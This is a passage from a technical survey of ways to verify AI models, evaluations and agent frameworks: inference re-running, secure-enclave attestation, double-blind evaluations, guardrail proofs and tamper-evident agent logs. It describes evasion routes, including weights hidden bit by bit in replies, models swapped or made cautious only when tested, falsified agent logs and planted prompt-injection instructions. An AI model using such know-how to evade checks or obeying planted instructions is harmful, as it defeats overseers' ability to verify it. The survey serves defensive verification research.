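The method missed the temperature change because honest runs on different types of GPU already differed by about as much. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

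The shared seed gives Token-DiFR a large advantage over tests that compare only the general distribution of replies. Within a few thousand tokens, it detected 8-bit compression, which model equality testing mostly missed on small models. It is also harder to evade. In one simulation, a provider compressed its model and then adjusted the temperature until its replies were, on average, as surprising as those from the uncompressed model. A test based on average surprisal did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

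An honest provider can also use such checks to find its own bugs. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had kept the most likely tokens from being chosen for weeks, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar but milder fault, in which the program ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens. Token-DiFR could detect even the subtlest version of this fault within 10,000 tokens when it used a scoring rule that gives more weight to rare large differences.

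Outsiders can use the method without a seed if they request greedy decoding. In November 2025 the researchers tried this on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two services gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of those used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the right model only when a customer requests greedy decoding. Detecting that would require seeds for ordinary requests. The researchers have not yet tested the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

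### How much the tolerance could hide

If a checker accepts small differences, whoever controls the server can hide messages in them. Rinberg and colleagues studied an attacker who has taken over a company's inference servers and wants to steal the model's weights by hiding them, a few bits at a time, in ordinary replies. In their defence, a separate system logs every request, reply and seed, and an isolated server re-runs a random sample with the Token-DiFR method.

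They calculate an upper limit on what could get through. Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position t. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to choose from this set, so a reply can carry at most

Σ log₂|Aₜ| bits

A position in the reply can carry hidden information only if the checker would accept more than one token there, and two acceptable tokens allow one bit. In the experiments, rounding made more than one token acceptable at only about 2% of positions. If there are two acceptable tokens at each of these, a 1,000-token reply can hide at most about 20 bits, or fewer than three letters of plain text.

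For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers' more careful bound was below 0.5% of the information the replies could otherwise carry. By this estimate, an attacker who could have stolen a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in the paper's abstract and as 0.01% in its introduction. They expect real attackers to fall well short of the bound, but warn that an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties than the 500 ordinary ones they tested, which would raise the bound.

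The bound covers only information hidden in the text of replies. It assumes that the log is complete, that the attacker cannot predict which replies the checker will pick, and that no information leaves the building by another route. A company defending itself against a thief can largely meet these conditions. An outside overseer who distrusts the company has a harder job, because the company would normally write the log. Cankaya adds that tolerance could hide changes to the software or extra work on the same chips. Statistical checks can limit such cheating but can't eliminate it, which is the main argument for exact repetition when the parties are rivals.

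### Repeating a published test result

Re-running can also support an evaluation claim, if a second party can repeat the test and get the same score. For that, the developer has to fix and publish the following:

- the weights, or a hash of them, in the exact compressed form that took the test
- every prompt in full, including the system prompt and the template around each question
- the test software and the program that ran the model, ideally as a reproducible build that anyone can recompile into an identical file
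- the settings, including the temperature, the seeds and the limit on length, plus the items on Cankaya's list if the match is to be exact
- the grader, whether that is an answer key or another model with its own instructions
- the number of attempts at each question and the rule for combining them

The last item alone can more than double a score. A model that solves each problem 40% of the time will score about 40% with one attempt per problem, but about 92% if the developer counts a problem as solved when any of five attempts succeeds.

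Small details of the prompt can also spoil a comparison. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the prompts changed slightly when their tests ran past midnight. This made the answers from different GPUs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked like a hardware problem until the researchers held the date constant. An inaccurate account of the grading, like the one Anthropic corrected in the Claude Fable 5 system card, can cause similar confusion.

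A model's test scores can change even when the weights, prompts and grader stay the same. Yuan and colleagues repeated tests of reasoning models while changing only the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. Across 12 set-ups, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, varied by up to nine percentage points, or about three of its 30 problems, even though the models used greedy decoding. The length of the answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens. If one model leads another by two problems on this test, the difference could therefore be due to the batch size or the GPUs.

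Outside hosts can introduce larger differences. Moonshot AI, which developed the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared other companies' deployments of the model with a reference version. Karvonen and colleagues report that some deployments reached only 61% to 72% similarity on rough measures of tool use. A customer who tried to reproduce a published Kimi K2 score through one of those companies could easily have got a different score and wrongly blamed Moonshot.

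A second party therefore needs to know how large a discrepancy is suspicious. If it repeats a test of n questions with new random seeds, the score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n), or about nine percentage points for 30 questions and 1.6 for 1,000. On a short test, both a matching score and one that is several points off are weak evidence about the developer's honesty. Averaging over many attempts reduces the random variation, and exact repetition eliminates it.

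### A correct number from a misleading test

Exact repetition can also confirm a lucky result. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark 20 times with different seeds, and the scores have a standard deviation of two points. The best run will typically score almost four points above the average. If the developer publishes that run with its seed, an auditor with the right software will reproduce the score exactly. Averaging several runs with new seeds would probably show that the published score was lucky.

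Repeating a test with new seeds does not reveal every kind of selection. A developer might try ten benchmarks and report only the three best scores, all of which would hold up however often the tests were repeated. The test may also be poor. If a safety test consists of crude requests that almost any model would refuse, a perfect score is easy to repeat but is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a skilled attacker. A successful repetition therefore supports the evaluation claim, but not the property claim that the developer draws from it or the completeness claim that there were no other runs.

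An overseer can make selection harder by having the developer publish a commitment to its test plan, including the seeds, before testing starts. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the report leaves out a test listed in the plan. But the developer could run tests privately before committing to a plan that it knows will go well. Re-running can check only recorded computations, so detecting those private tests would require other evidence, perhaps from taps on the data centre's network.

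## Prototype evaluations inside secure enclaves

Testing a closed model usually requires the developer to share its weights or the tester to share its questions. Both want to keep these secret, the tester because the questions could end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect testers' secrets particularly poorly.

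A secure enclave could let both sides keep their secrets. Each side sends encrypted material to a machine whose memory neither can read. The machine runs an agreed program and releases only the agreed result. Several research groups have built prototypes, which mainly support an evaluation claim, that a particular test ran on particular weights and gave a particular result. With extra work, they can also support an identity claim about the public service. The overseer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has physically attacked the machine.

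### Remote attestation step by step

Before either side sends anything, it needs to know what software the enclave is running. *Remote attestation* is a way to find out from a distance. Trask and colleagues describe a version for current server chips:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
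2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The layers include the firmware, the operating system and the application. The resulting hashes are called *measurements*.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
4. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once. The enclave returns a signed report containing the measurements, the nonce and its new public key.
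5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts its data with the enclave's public key and sends it.

The operator could invent a report if reports were not signed, or replay a genuine one from before it altered the software if there were no nonce. If the report did not include the enclave's public key, the operator could show a report from a machine running the unaltered software and receive the data on a different machine.

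The order of measurement matters too. In simplified form, if H is the hash function and mₖ is the measurement after k layers, then

mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁, H(layer k))

A change to layer 2 changes m₂ and every later value. A corrupted layer could misreport the layers above it, but the layer below has already measured the corrupted one.

These measurements describe the software as it loads. In an example from Trask and colleagues, an enclave accepts remote logins, so an administrator could change the program after the verifier has seen the report. The software therefore has to block logins and restrict outgoing messages. Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave would halt if a model under test tampered with its own weights or the test software. The same example casts doubt on this, because the enclave would detect tampering only if some part of it kept measuring after start-up.

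### Why the build has to be reproducible

If a program's measurement, which is a hash, matches yesterday's, the verifier knows that the program hasn't changed, but not whether it sends test questions to the developer. Publishing the source code does not fully solve this, because the enclave runs a compiled file. Compilers often add details such as the time and the folder name, so two people who compile the same source can get files with different hashes.

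A reproducible build removes those differences. Anyone can then compile the published source, hash the result and compare it with the enclave's report. Most verifiers won't do this themselves, but they can rely on others. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. Somebody still has to read the source code. Thompson's attack also remains possible, since everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted file.

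Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because the manufacturers don't publish the source code. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same version, so an operator can't use those layers to target one victim.

Someone also has to keep the list of expected values. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An agency that decides which hashes are approved has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

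### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge that covers both a safety test and the replies that users get afterwards. It has six goals:

- The attestation identifies the model's weights and code by their hashes.
- It also identifies the approved version of the audit.
- The weights and the audit questions stay secret.
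- The hashes and the build instructions are public.
- The enclave keeps nothing from one session to the next.
- Users can check that a later reply came from the audited model.

The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, which they compressed to 4-bit precision so that it would fit into the enclave. The benchmarks tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The enclave ran on Amazon's cloud service and had no GPU. The table compares it with an ordinary processor running the same compressed model, and with a GPU running the model at 16-bit precision.

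| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave ran about 10% slower than the ordinary processor but cost about twice as much, because it needed a larger machine with some cores set aside. Running without a GPU added much more to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues say that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their own prices give that ratio for the ordinary processor and about 48 for the enclave. They expect an enclave with a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

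The system uses a hash of the model's weights to link the audit to later replies. When the audit ends, the enclave signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the weights and the audit, and posts it to a public log. Another enclave, which serves users, downloads this statement and includes it in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the serving enclave hashes the weights and shuts down if the hash differs from that of the audited model. Otherwise, it returns each reply with a signed record of the model's hash, the question, the reply and the audit result.

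This also helps an honest developer, because the serving enclave would refuse a wrong version deployed by mistake. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the model driving during an accident had passed its audit.

A developer whose model is too big for the audit enclave may audit a compressed copy and serve the original, with an attestation that the copy was made from it. This is a weakness in the design because the two can still behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed model scored about seven points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit one, although a difference in settings may explain part of the gap. Auditing the exact file that the developer will serve would be safer.

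### Attesting data, training and tests

Attestation can also cover earlier stages of a model's life. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses separate enclaves to measure a training dataset, train a model on it, test the model and run it. Each enclave signs a statement that identifies its inputs and outputs by their hashes, and a verifier can join statements that share a hash. Suppose one enclave signs a statement that the model with hash c scored 81% on the test set with hash t, and another signs a statement that the model with hash c gave a certain reply. The verifier can conclude that the reply came from a model that scored 81% on that test set. To know whether the test set is any good, the verifier needs a certificate from someone it trusts, such as the organisation that published the test set.

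Duddu and colleagues call these "property attestations". The properties are measured figures, such as accuracy on a given dataset or the ratio of men to women in the training data. A chain of these attestations can support an evaluation claim, but not a broad property claim such as "this model is safe".

Laminator ran on ordinary processors, with classifiers of fewer than 15 million weights. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* reports that the measurements added at most about 2% to the time for dataset statistics and less than 0.4% for training and testing. Attesting a single prediction added proportionally more, between 39% and 3,955%, because the prediction itself took so little time. The researchers reduced this overhead to about 1% or less by attesting a signing key once and using it to sign each prediction.

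*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using an enclave on an Intel processor together with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The GPU produces its own attestation, which PAL*M includes in the evidence. If the operator attached an ordinary GPU instead, this attestation would be missing and the verifier would notice.

Large training datasets pose another problem, because they often don't fit in the enclave's memory and stay on a disk that the operator controls. The operator could let the enclave measure one version and then swap in another for training. PAL*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, so the system needs a combined hash that doesn't depend on the order:

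M = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod p

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h turns a record and its position into a number, and p is a large prime. If three records gave 3, 5 and 7 and p were 11, the product would be 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, whatever order the numbers are multiplied in. If somebody altered the second record so that it gave 4, the remainder would be 7. Hashing the position along with the record prevents the operator from secretly rearranging the dataset.

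This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, which matters little when the main computation takes much longer. The table shows the times for several tasks. The tasks ran in an enclave for both columns, so the differences between the columns don't include the time the enclave itself adds.

| Task | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
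| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Computing statistics on a training dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |
| A 50-prompt chat with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

PAL*M increased the time for a single prompt from about 15 seconds to 43, mostly because it hashed the whole model first. A service that hashed the model once at start-up would avoid most of this delay.

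Attested training would give the bank in Goldwasser's example much of the proof it needs that an outside company followed the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The bank would still have to make sure the company did not choose the random numbers. Attestation also doesn't support a completeness claim, because the company could have trained other models on other machines.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

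OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried an enclave evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open-source model, as a stand-in for its own. The test consisted of five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio. The model and dataset were already public, so neither side risked revealing a secret. The pilot showed which security features were still missing.

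On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real secrets on both sides. Trask and colleagues give the technical details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model from Google DeepMind, with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

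The tests ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. The weights entered the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. PySyft, OpenMined's software, ran code only after both sides had approved it. In this design, the party that rents the machine can turn it off but has no other special privileges. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

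Each side would normally read all the code before approving it, but some of the code is secret too. Google does not want to reveal exactly how Gemini works, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For instance, hidden code could add two tables of numbers but could not open a network connection. A tool inside the enclave checks the hidden parts against the list and attests to the result, so each side can approve code it has not fully read.

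The rule keeps the questions from leaking, but it doesn't show that the hidden code handles them like any other input. A program limited to approved arithmetic could still detect a safety test and make the model respond more cautiously.

The pilot also did not fully apply the rule. Gemini relies on proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect some of the code or check it against the list. Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys, although its source is open and Google publishes the expected measurements. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the developer, the cloud operator and part of the verification process. The set-up protects well against accidents, such as test prompts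 ending up in a log that Google later uses for training, but it protects against a deceptive Google much less than the design is meant to.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and report no measurement from the pilot. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time. Larger models would also need enclaves that span many GPUs, which the team has not yet tried.

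Fifteen of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. AVERI and the Singapore institute were involved, which makes it more credible that the tests took place as described. But the paper does not give Gemini's scores or a hash of the weights, so other outsiders can't tell how well the model did or exactly which file the evaluators tested.

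Private questions can also make it harder for a developer to publish only its best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the one with the highest score. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator has to approve every run, so it knows how many times the developer has used its questions, but not what the developer tried on other tests.

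### Linking the tested weights to the public service

Even if the Gemini pilot had followed the design exactly, AVERI would have known only that it had tested the file Google loaded into the enclave. It would have had no evidence that the public Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite service runs the same file. A developer can easily tell an enclave evaluation from ordinary use, so a deceptive developer could load a specially cautious model for the evaluation. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim *unbound* when this link between the tested system and the public one is missing.

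As in Attestable Audits, one commitment can bind the claim if the developer uses it in both places:

1. The developer publishes c, the hash of the weights.
2. The test enclave hashes the weights it loads and signs a statement that the model with hash c got result R on test t.
3. The public service runs in another enclave, which also hashes its weights. It signs each reply with a statement that the model with hash c gave reply r to question q.
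4. A user or regulator checks both signatures and compares the two hashes with the published one.

If the developer tests a cautious model and serves a different one, the hashes won't match. If it runs the model on an ordinary machine outside the enclave, it can't produce a valid signature for the reply. But the developer could still use the enclave only for customers who ask for signed replies and give everyone else a cheaper model. Customers who check are protected, but a regulator can't conclude from its own signed replies that everyone gets the same model.

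A developer could also run the test in an enclave and use zero-knowledge proofs for the public service. FlashProve uses its own form of commitment, so the test enclave would have to compute that commitment too and sign a statement that both commitments refer to the same weights. PAL*M already links two kinds of hash for one dataset in a similar way. The test would also need to use the integer version of the model that FlashProve's proofs cover.

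### When the service adds prompts, filters or routing

Matching weights show that the same model is running, but a system prompt or filter can change what users get from it. Bicakci's design therefore measures the prompt template and scoring rules along with the model and software. A chat service could similarly publish hashes of its weights, system prompt, filters, routing rule and settings, and the test enclave would load all of these components.

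A separate hash for each part would let an overseer see which part had changed. If Anthropic had published these hashes for Claude Fable 5, the one for the biology classifier would have changed between June and August. If the hash for the weights had stayed the same, a regulator would have known to repeat the tests on biology questions but could still have relied on June's tests of the bare model.

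A system prompt also complicates the signed record of each reply. If the operator adds the prompt before the question reaches the enclave, the enclave will sign a longer input than the one the user typed, and the user's check will fail. The enclave should therefore add the prompt itself and sign the user's question and the prompt's hash separately. The operator can keep the wording secret by adding a long random number before hashing. The user will then know the prompt is the one used in the test, without being able to read it.

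If a filter runs outside the enclave, rewriting a reply means the signature no longer matches, and blocking a question before it reaches the enclave leaves no signed record. Running the filter inside the enclave solves both problems and can support a claim that the filter ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) takes this approach for AI agents.

Routing is harder because several models share one name. When Fable 5 passes a question to Claude Opus 5, the record should include Opus 5's hash, and the user needs test results for Opus 5. The enclave also has to measure the program that chooses between the models. Otherwise, the operator could publish a score from a test that mostly used the stronger model but send most users' questions to the weaker one, even while labeling every reply correctly. Asokan lists attesting such routers as future work.

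A list published in advance can't include documents the service looks up for a particular question, so the enclave can only record their hashes with the reply, as PAL*M does with the earlier turns of a conversation.

Finally, any edit changes a hash completely, so a new hash doesn't show whether the operator corrected a typo or replaced the model. If an operator edits its system prompt every week, an audit of the whole configuration will match the service for only a week. An overseer could require the operator to repeat a short automatic test in the enclave after each change and post the result to a public log. PAL*M's MMLU test of Llama 3.1 8B took less than nine minutes, so this would be practical for a model of that size. Tests that people have to grade, like AVERI's, would take longer to repeat, and the overseer would have to decide which changes warrant one.

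## Prototype checks on agent frameworks and their guardrails

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as reading files, searching the web and sending emails. The model only generates requests for these steps. An *agent framework*, the software around the model, gives it instructions and tools, carries out its requests, and records what happened. The framework's owner may be a different company from the model's developer, or a single programmer who pays for access to the model. An overseer who is satisfied that the right weights are running therefore still can't assume that the framework's owner is trustworthy.

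Prototypes from 2025 and 2026 can provide evidence that a particular guardrail or agent program ran. Some also provide partial evidence that a record of the agent's actions is complete. All of them require the overseer to trust someone other than the framework's owner, such as a chip manufacturer, a notary or the services the agent calls.

### One request through the framework

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Suppose an employee asks this agent to send a contract to the firm's outside lawyer. A dishonest or faulty framework could interfere at every stage:

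1. It puts the firm's standing instructions and a list of tools ahead of the request. It could leave out a safety rule or add a hidden instruction.
2. It sends all of this to a model. It could use a cheaper model than the firm advertises.
3. It receives the model's reply, which asks to open the contract. It could ignore or alter what the model asked for.
4. It runs the guardrail, a program that blocks forbidden actions. It could skip the check or disregard the verdict.
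5. It opens the contract and passes the text to the model. It could pass on different text, and the model would probably not notice.
6. It repeats these stages until the email has gone, then gives the employee the model's final message. It could change the message.
7. It writes the log. It could omit or invent any of the above.

A zero-knowledge proof of the model's reply covers only what happens between stages 2 and 3. The proof would still pass if the framework had given the model a false document or skipped the guardrail.

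*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found an apparently innocent fault at stages 3 and 7 in SWE-agent, a widely used framework for fixing software. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three together, it rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves a log that contains neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it left replies out of the log for this or a similar reason. Everything in those logs was true, and a reader could not have told that anything was missing.

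### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* deals with stage 4 and describes a system for a developer who claims to use a public guardrail but wants to keep the rest of its agent secret. The guardrail sits inside a *wrapper*, an open-source program that all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. The wrapper starts in a secure enclave, which measures it by hashing its code. The developer then loads the private agent, which the enclave does not measure.

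When a user sends a question x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a reply r. It computes a commitment to both:

d = Hash(x, r)

The enclave signs an attestation containing d and the wrapper's hash. The user can independently compute the hash from the public code and d from the question and reply on the screen. If both values match those in the attestation and the signature is valid, the published guardrail handled that exchange.

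The researchers tested this on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the reply in 100, and the user's check detected every alteration. The agent's replies and the guardrail's checks took 25% to 38% longer inside an enclave than outside one, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mainly because the guardrail and everything it depends on must fit in the enclave's memory. That is still only about $140 a month, compared with $8.

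The researchers warn that nobody should advertise this as proof of safety. Their content filter, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of unsafe items (a recall of 0.54). The attestation would have been valid for those items too, because the filter did run. A dishonest developer could also test wording against the public guardrail in private until something got past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail altogether, so the researchers suggest limiting the private part to text instructions.

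The proof also depends on outside model services. The agent used GPT-5.1, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a model marketplace. An attestation therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to a service named Llama Guard 3 and acted on the answer, but it does not show which weights produced that answer. The proof would still have passed if the host had substituted a weaker filter.

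### Attesting the whole agent

A user of Proof-of-Guardrail learns nothing about the agent's own instructions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that also measures the agent. It runs the agent and the model in an enclave that spans an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. When a task ends, the enclave signs a report that covers the agent's code, the model, any extra weights that customise it, the rules it must follow, the user's request and the result.

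Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can reuse most of that work, so a new request adds about 0.2 seconds. Excluding measurement time, each step of a task took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs.

Omega also checks each tool call against rules that the agent cannot change, such as a list of permitted email addresses. The researchers planted malicious instructions in a model's context, such as an instruction to email a file of passwords to a stranger. About 98% of these attacks worked without the rules and none worked with them, although one of the five kinds of attack failed only if the user refused to confirm the action. The researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so an attack they did not foresee might succeed.

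The prototype runs without the design's hardware barrier between agents and the software that supervises them, and the researchers tested it without the measured start-up that the attestations rely on. The results are good evidence that such a system's overhead would be acceptable, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a hostile agent.

### Proving which server replied

Omega needs the model's weights inside its enclave, but most programmers who build on closed models such as Claude or GPT have to call the developer's service. Over an ordinary encrypted web connection, the framework can check that it is talking to the right server, but it can't prove this to anyone else. Both ends hold the same secret keys, so the framework could forge a transcript afterwards.

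*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a *notary*, an outside party that holds part of the key during the connection. The framework can't complete the connection alone, and the notary can't read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The framework can then reveal the relevant parts and hide others, such as its password for the service.

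A direct call to GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds and a notarised one took 3.3. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a notarised call took 7.3 seconds, because each call resends the whole conversation. Across five models, notarised calls at the 32nd message took between 1.9 and 7.9 times as long as direct ones. An enclave that relays and signs the messages is faster, adding at most about 20% to the time of a direct call, but it handles the text unencrypted. The researchers built a trading agent that uses the relay for public prices and the notary for its calls to Claude.

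These proofs identify a server, not a set of weights, so they don't establish which model ran. The overseer has to trust the model provider to run the right model and the notary not to help the framework's owner forge a transcript. The owner could also run the agent several times and show only the decision they liked, or present an old proof as new.

Another company may stand between the framework and the model. Many agents use a *router*, a service that forwards requests to several providers and can read and rewrite everything that passes through it. A router that changes one command in a model's reply could take over a programmer's computer. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) moved the part of a router that handles messages into an enclave. The user's software sends nothing until it has checked the enclave's attestation. This design blocked all the attacks they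 tried and added about six milliseconds per request.

The trusted code on the message path is 851 lines, which makes it practical to inspect. When the researchers planted ten faults in the code, one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The enclave protects messages from the router's operator, but not from a dishonest framework or model provider.

### What a hash chain reveals

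Most frameworks offer none of these proofs, so an overseer has to rely on the log. A common way to protect a log is a *hash chain*, which links each entry to the one before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each row's hash covers the previous row's hash and the row's own number and contents.

A toy version shows how this works. Give each event a number, and let the new hash be the last two digits of three times the previous hash plus that number, starting from zero. The agent reads a contract (12), emails it to a journalist (45) and emails it to the lawyer (30):

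| Log | After reading | After emailing the journalist | After emailing the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 | 81 | 73 |
| Second entry deleted later | 12 | none | 73 in the log, but 66 when recalculated |
| Second entry never written | 12 | none | 66 |

Deleting the second entry leaves a hash that doesn't match. But if the framework never records the email to the journalist, the chain is consistent. The log's owner can also get the same chain later by deleting the entry and recalculating everything after it, and only somebody who had kept the number 73 would notice.

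*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain of this kind, made with a secret key, exposed all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. The simulated attacker did not have the key, but a framework's owner normally would.

An *append-only log* makes past entries harder to change. It arranges the hashes in a tree, so a short proof can show that an entry is present and that the log still contains all earlier entries. For a log of 80 million events, the proof takes about 3 kilobytes, according to earlier work cited in *Right to History* (2026). Outsiders still need to keep copies of the hash at the top of the tree, or the owner could replace the whole log.

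None of this helps with an entry that was false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to an agent framework, then made the framework falsify its log as it ran. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28. They also examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

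### A second record of the same run

Dai and colleagues therefore added a second log, called a ledger, that the framework doesn't control. It records all traffic between the framework and the model, and every program the framework starts on its machine. The framework left out any message that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed any that appears only in its own log.

The researchers fixed their rules for comparing the two logs before collecting a set of 84 runs. The comparison then found 64 of 66 planted alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. Reading the framework's log alone worked much less well. In an earlier set of runs, one language model given only that log flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

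A framework can also give the model false information, in which case the traffic between them contains the same falsehood as the log. The researchers simulated this by changing the result of a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it. The ledger still exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed test to alter, because it had separately recorded that the test program ended with an error. But the ledger records only whether a program failed, so it could miss a subtler change to the program's output.

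The framework must be unable to bypass the ledger. In the 84 runs, the framework's only connection to the outside world went through the logging program. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, has outside observers number the messages on each channel, so that a missing message leaves a gap in the sequence. Neither method reveals actions on an unmonitored channel.

Whoever runs the ledger could also falsify it. To test for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every copy matched the ledger. An overseer could use such copies to check an operator, as long as the provider keeps them and agrees to share them.

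### Signed receipts from the tools

The services that an agent calls can also keep records. In Figuera (2026), *Notarized Agents*, the service signs a receipt for each call with hashes of the request and the result, encrypts it for the agent's owner, and posts it to a public log. The framework does not have the service's signing key, so it cannot forge or alter a receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach the public log. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt receipts for a regulator, who could then read them without the owner's help.

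In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the framework signs the receipts itself. This catches a model that falsely claims to have searched a mailbox, but it does not protect against the framework's owner, who can sign false receipts.

Even a set of receipts from independent services can be incomplete. A call to a service that does not issue receipts leaves none, and no service had adopted the scheme when Figuera wrote in May 2026. The public log's operator could also withhold ten of twenty receipts, and the ten it returned would all pass their checks. Figuera's remedies include posting each receipt to several independent logs.

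The services may be dishonest as well. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a tool, validly signed by its publisher, for reading text from images. In every trial, the tool kept material from earlier calls and leaked it in later requests.

### Who should keep which records

Zhao's example shows how separate records can settle a claim. A firm says that a person approves every external email. On March 6, its agent emails an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows that an employee confirmed this in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. But the authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this single email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email that left the gateway with an approval.

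The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for many uses. Zhao points out that the relevant article does not say which records would settle a particular claim. The prototypes suggest that someone other than the framework's owner should keep at least these:

| Record | Suitable keeper | What it can expose |
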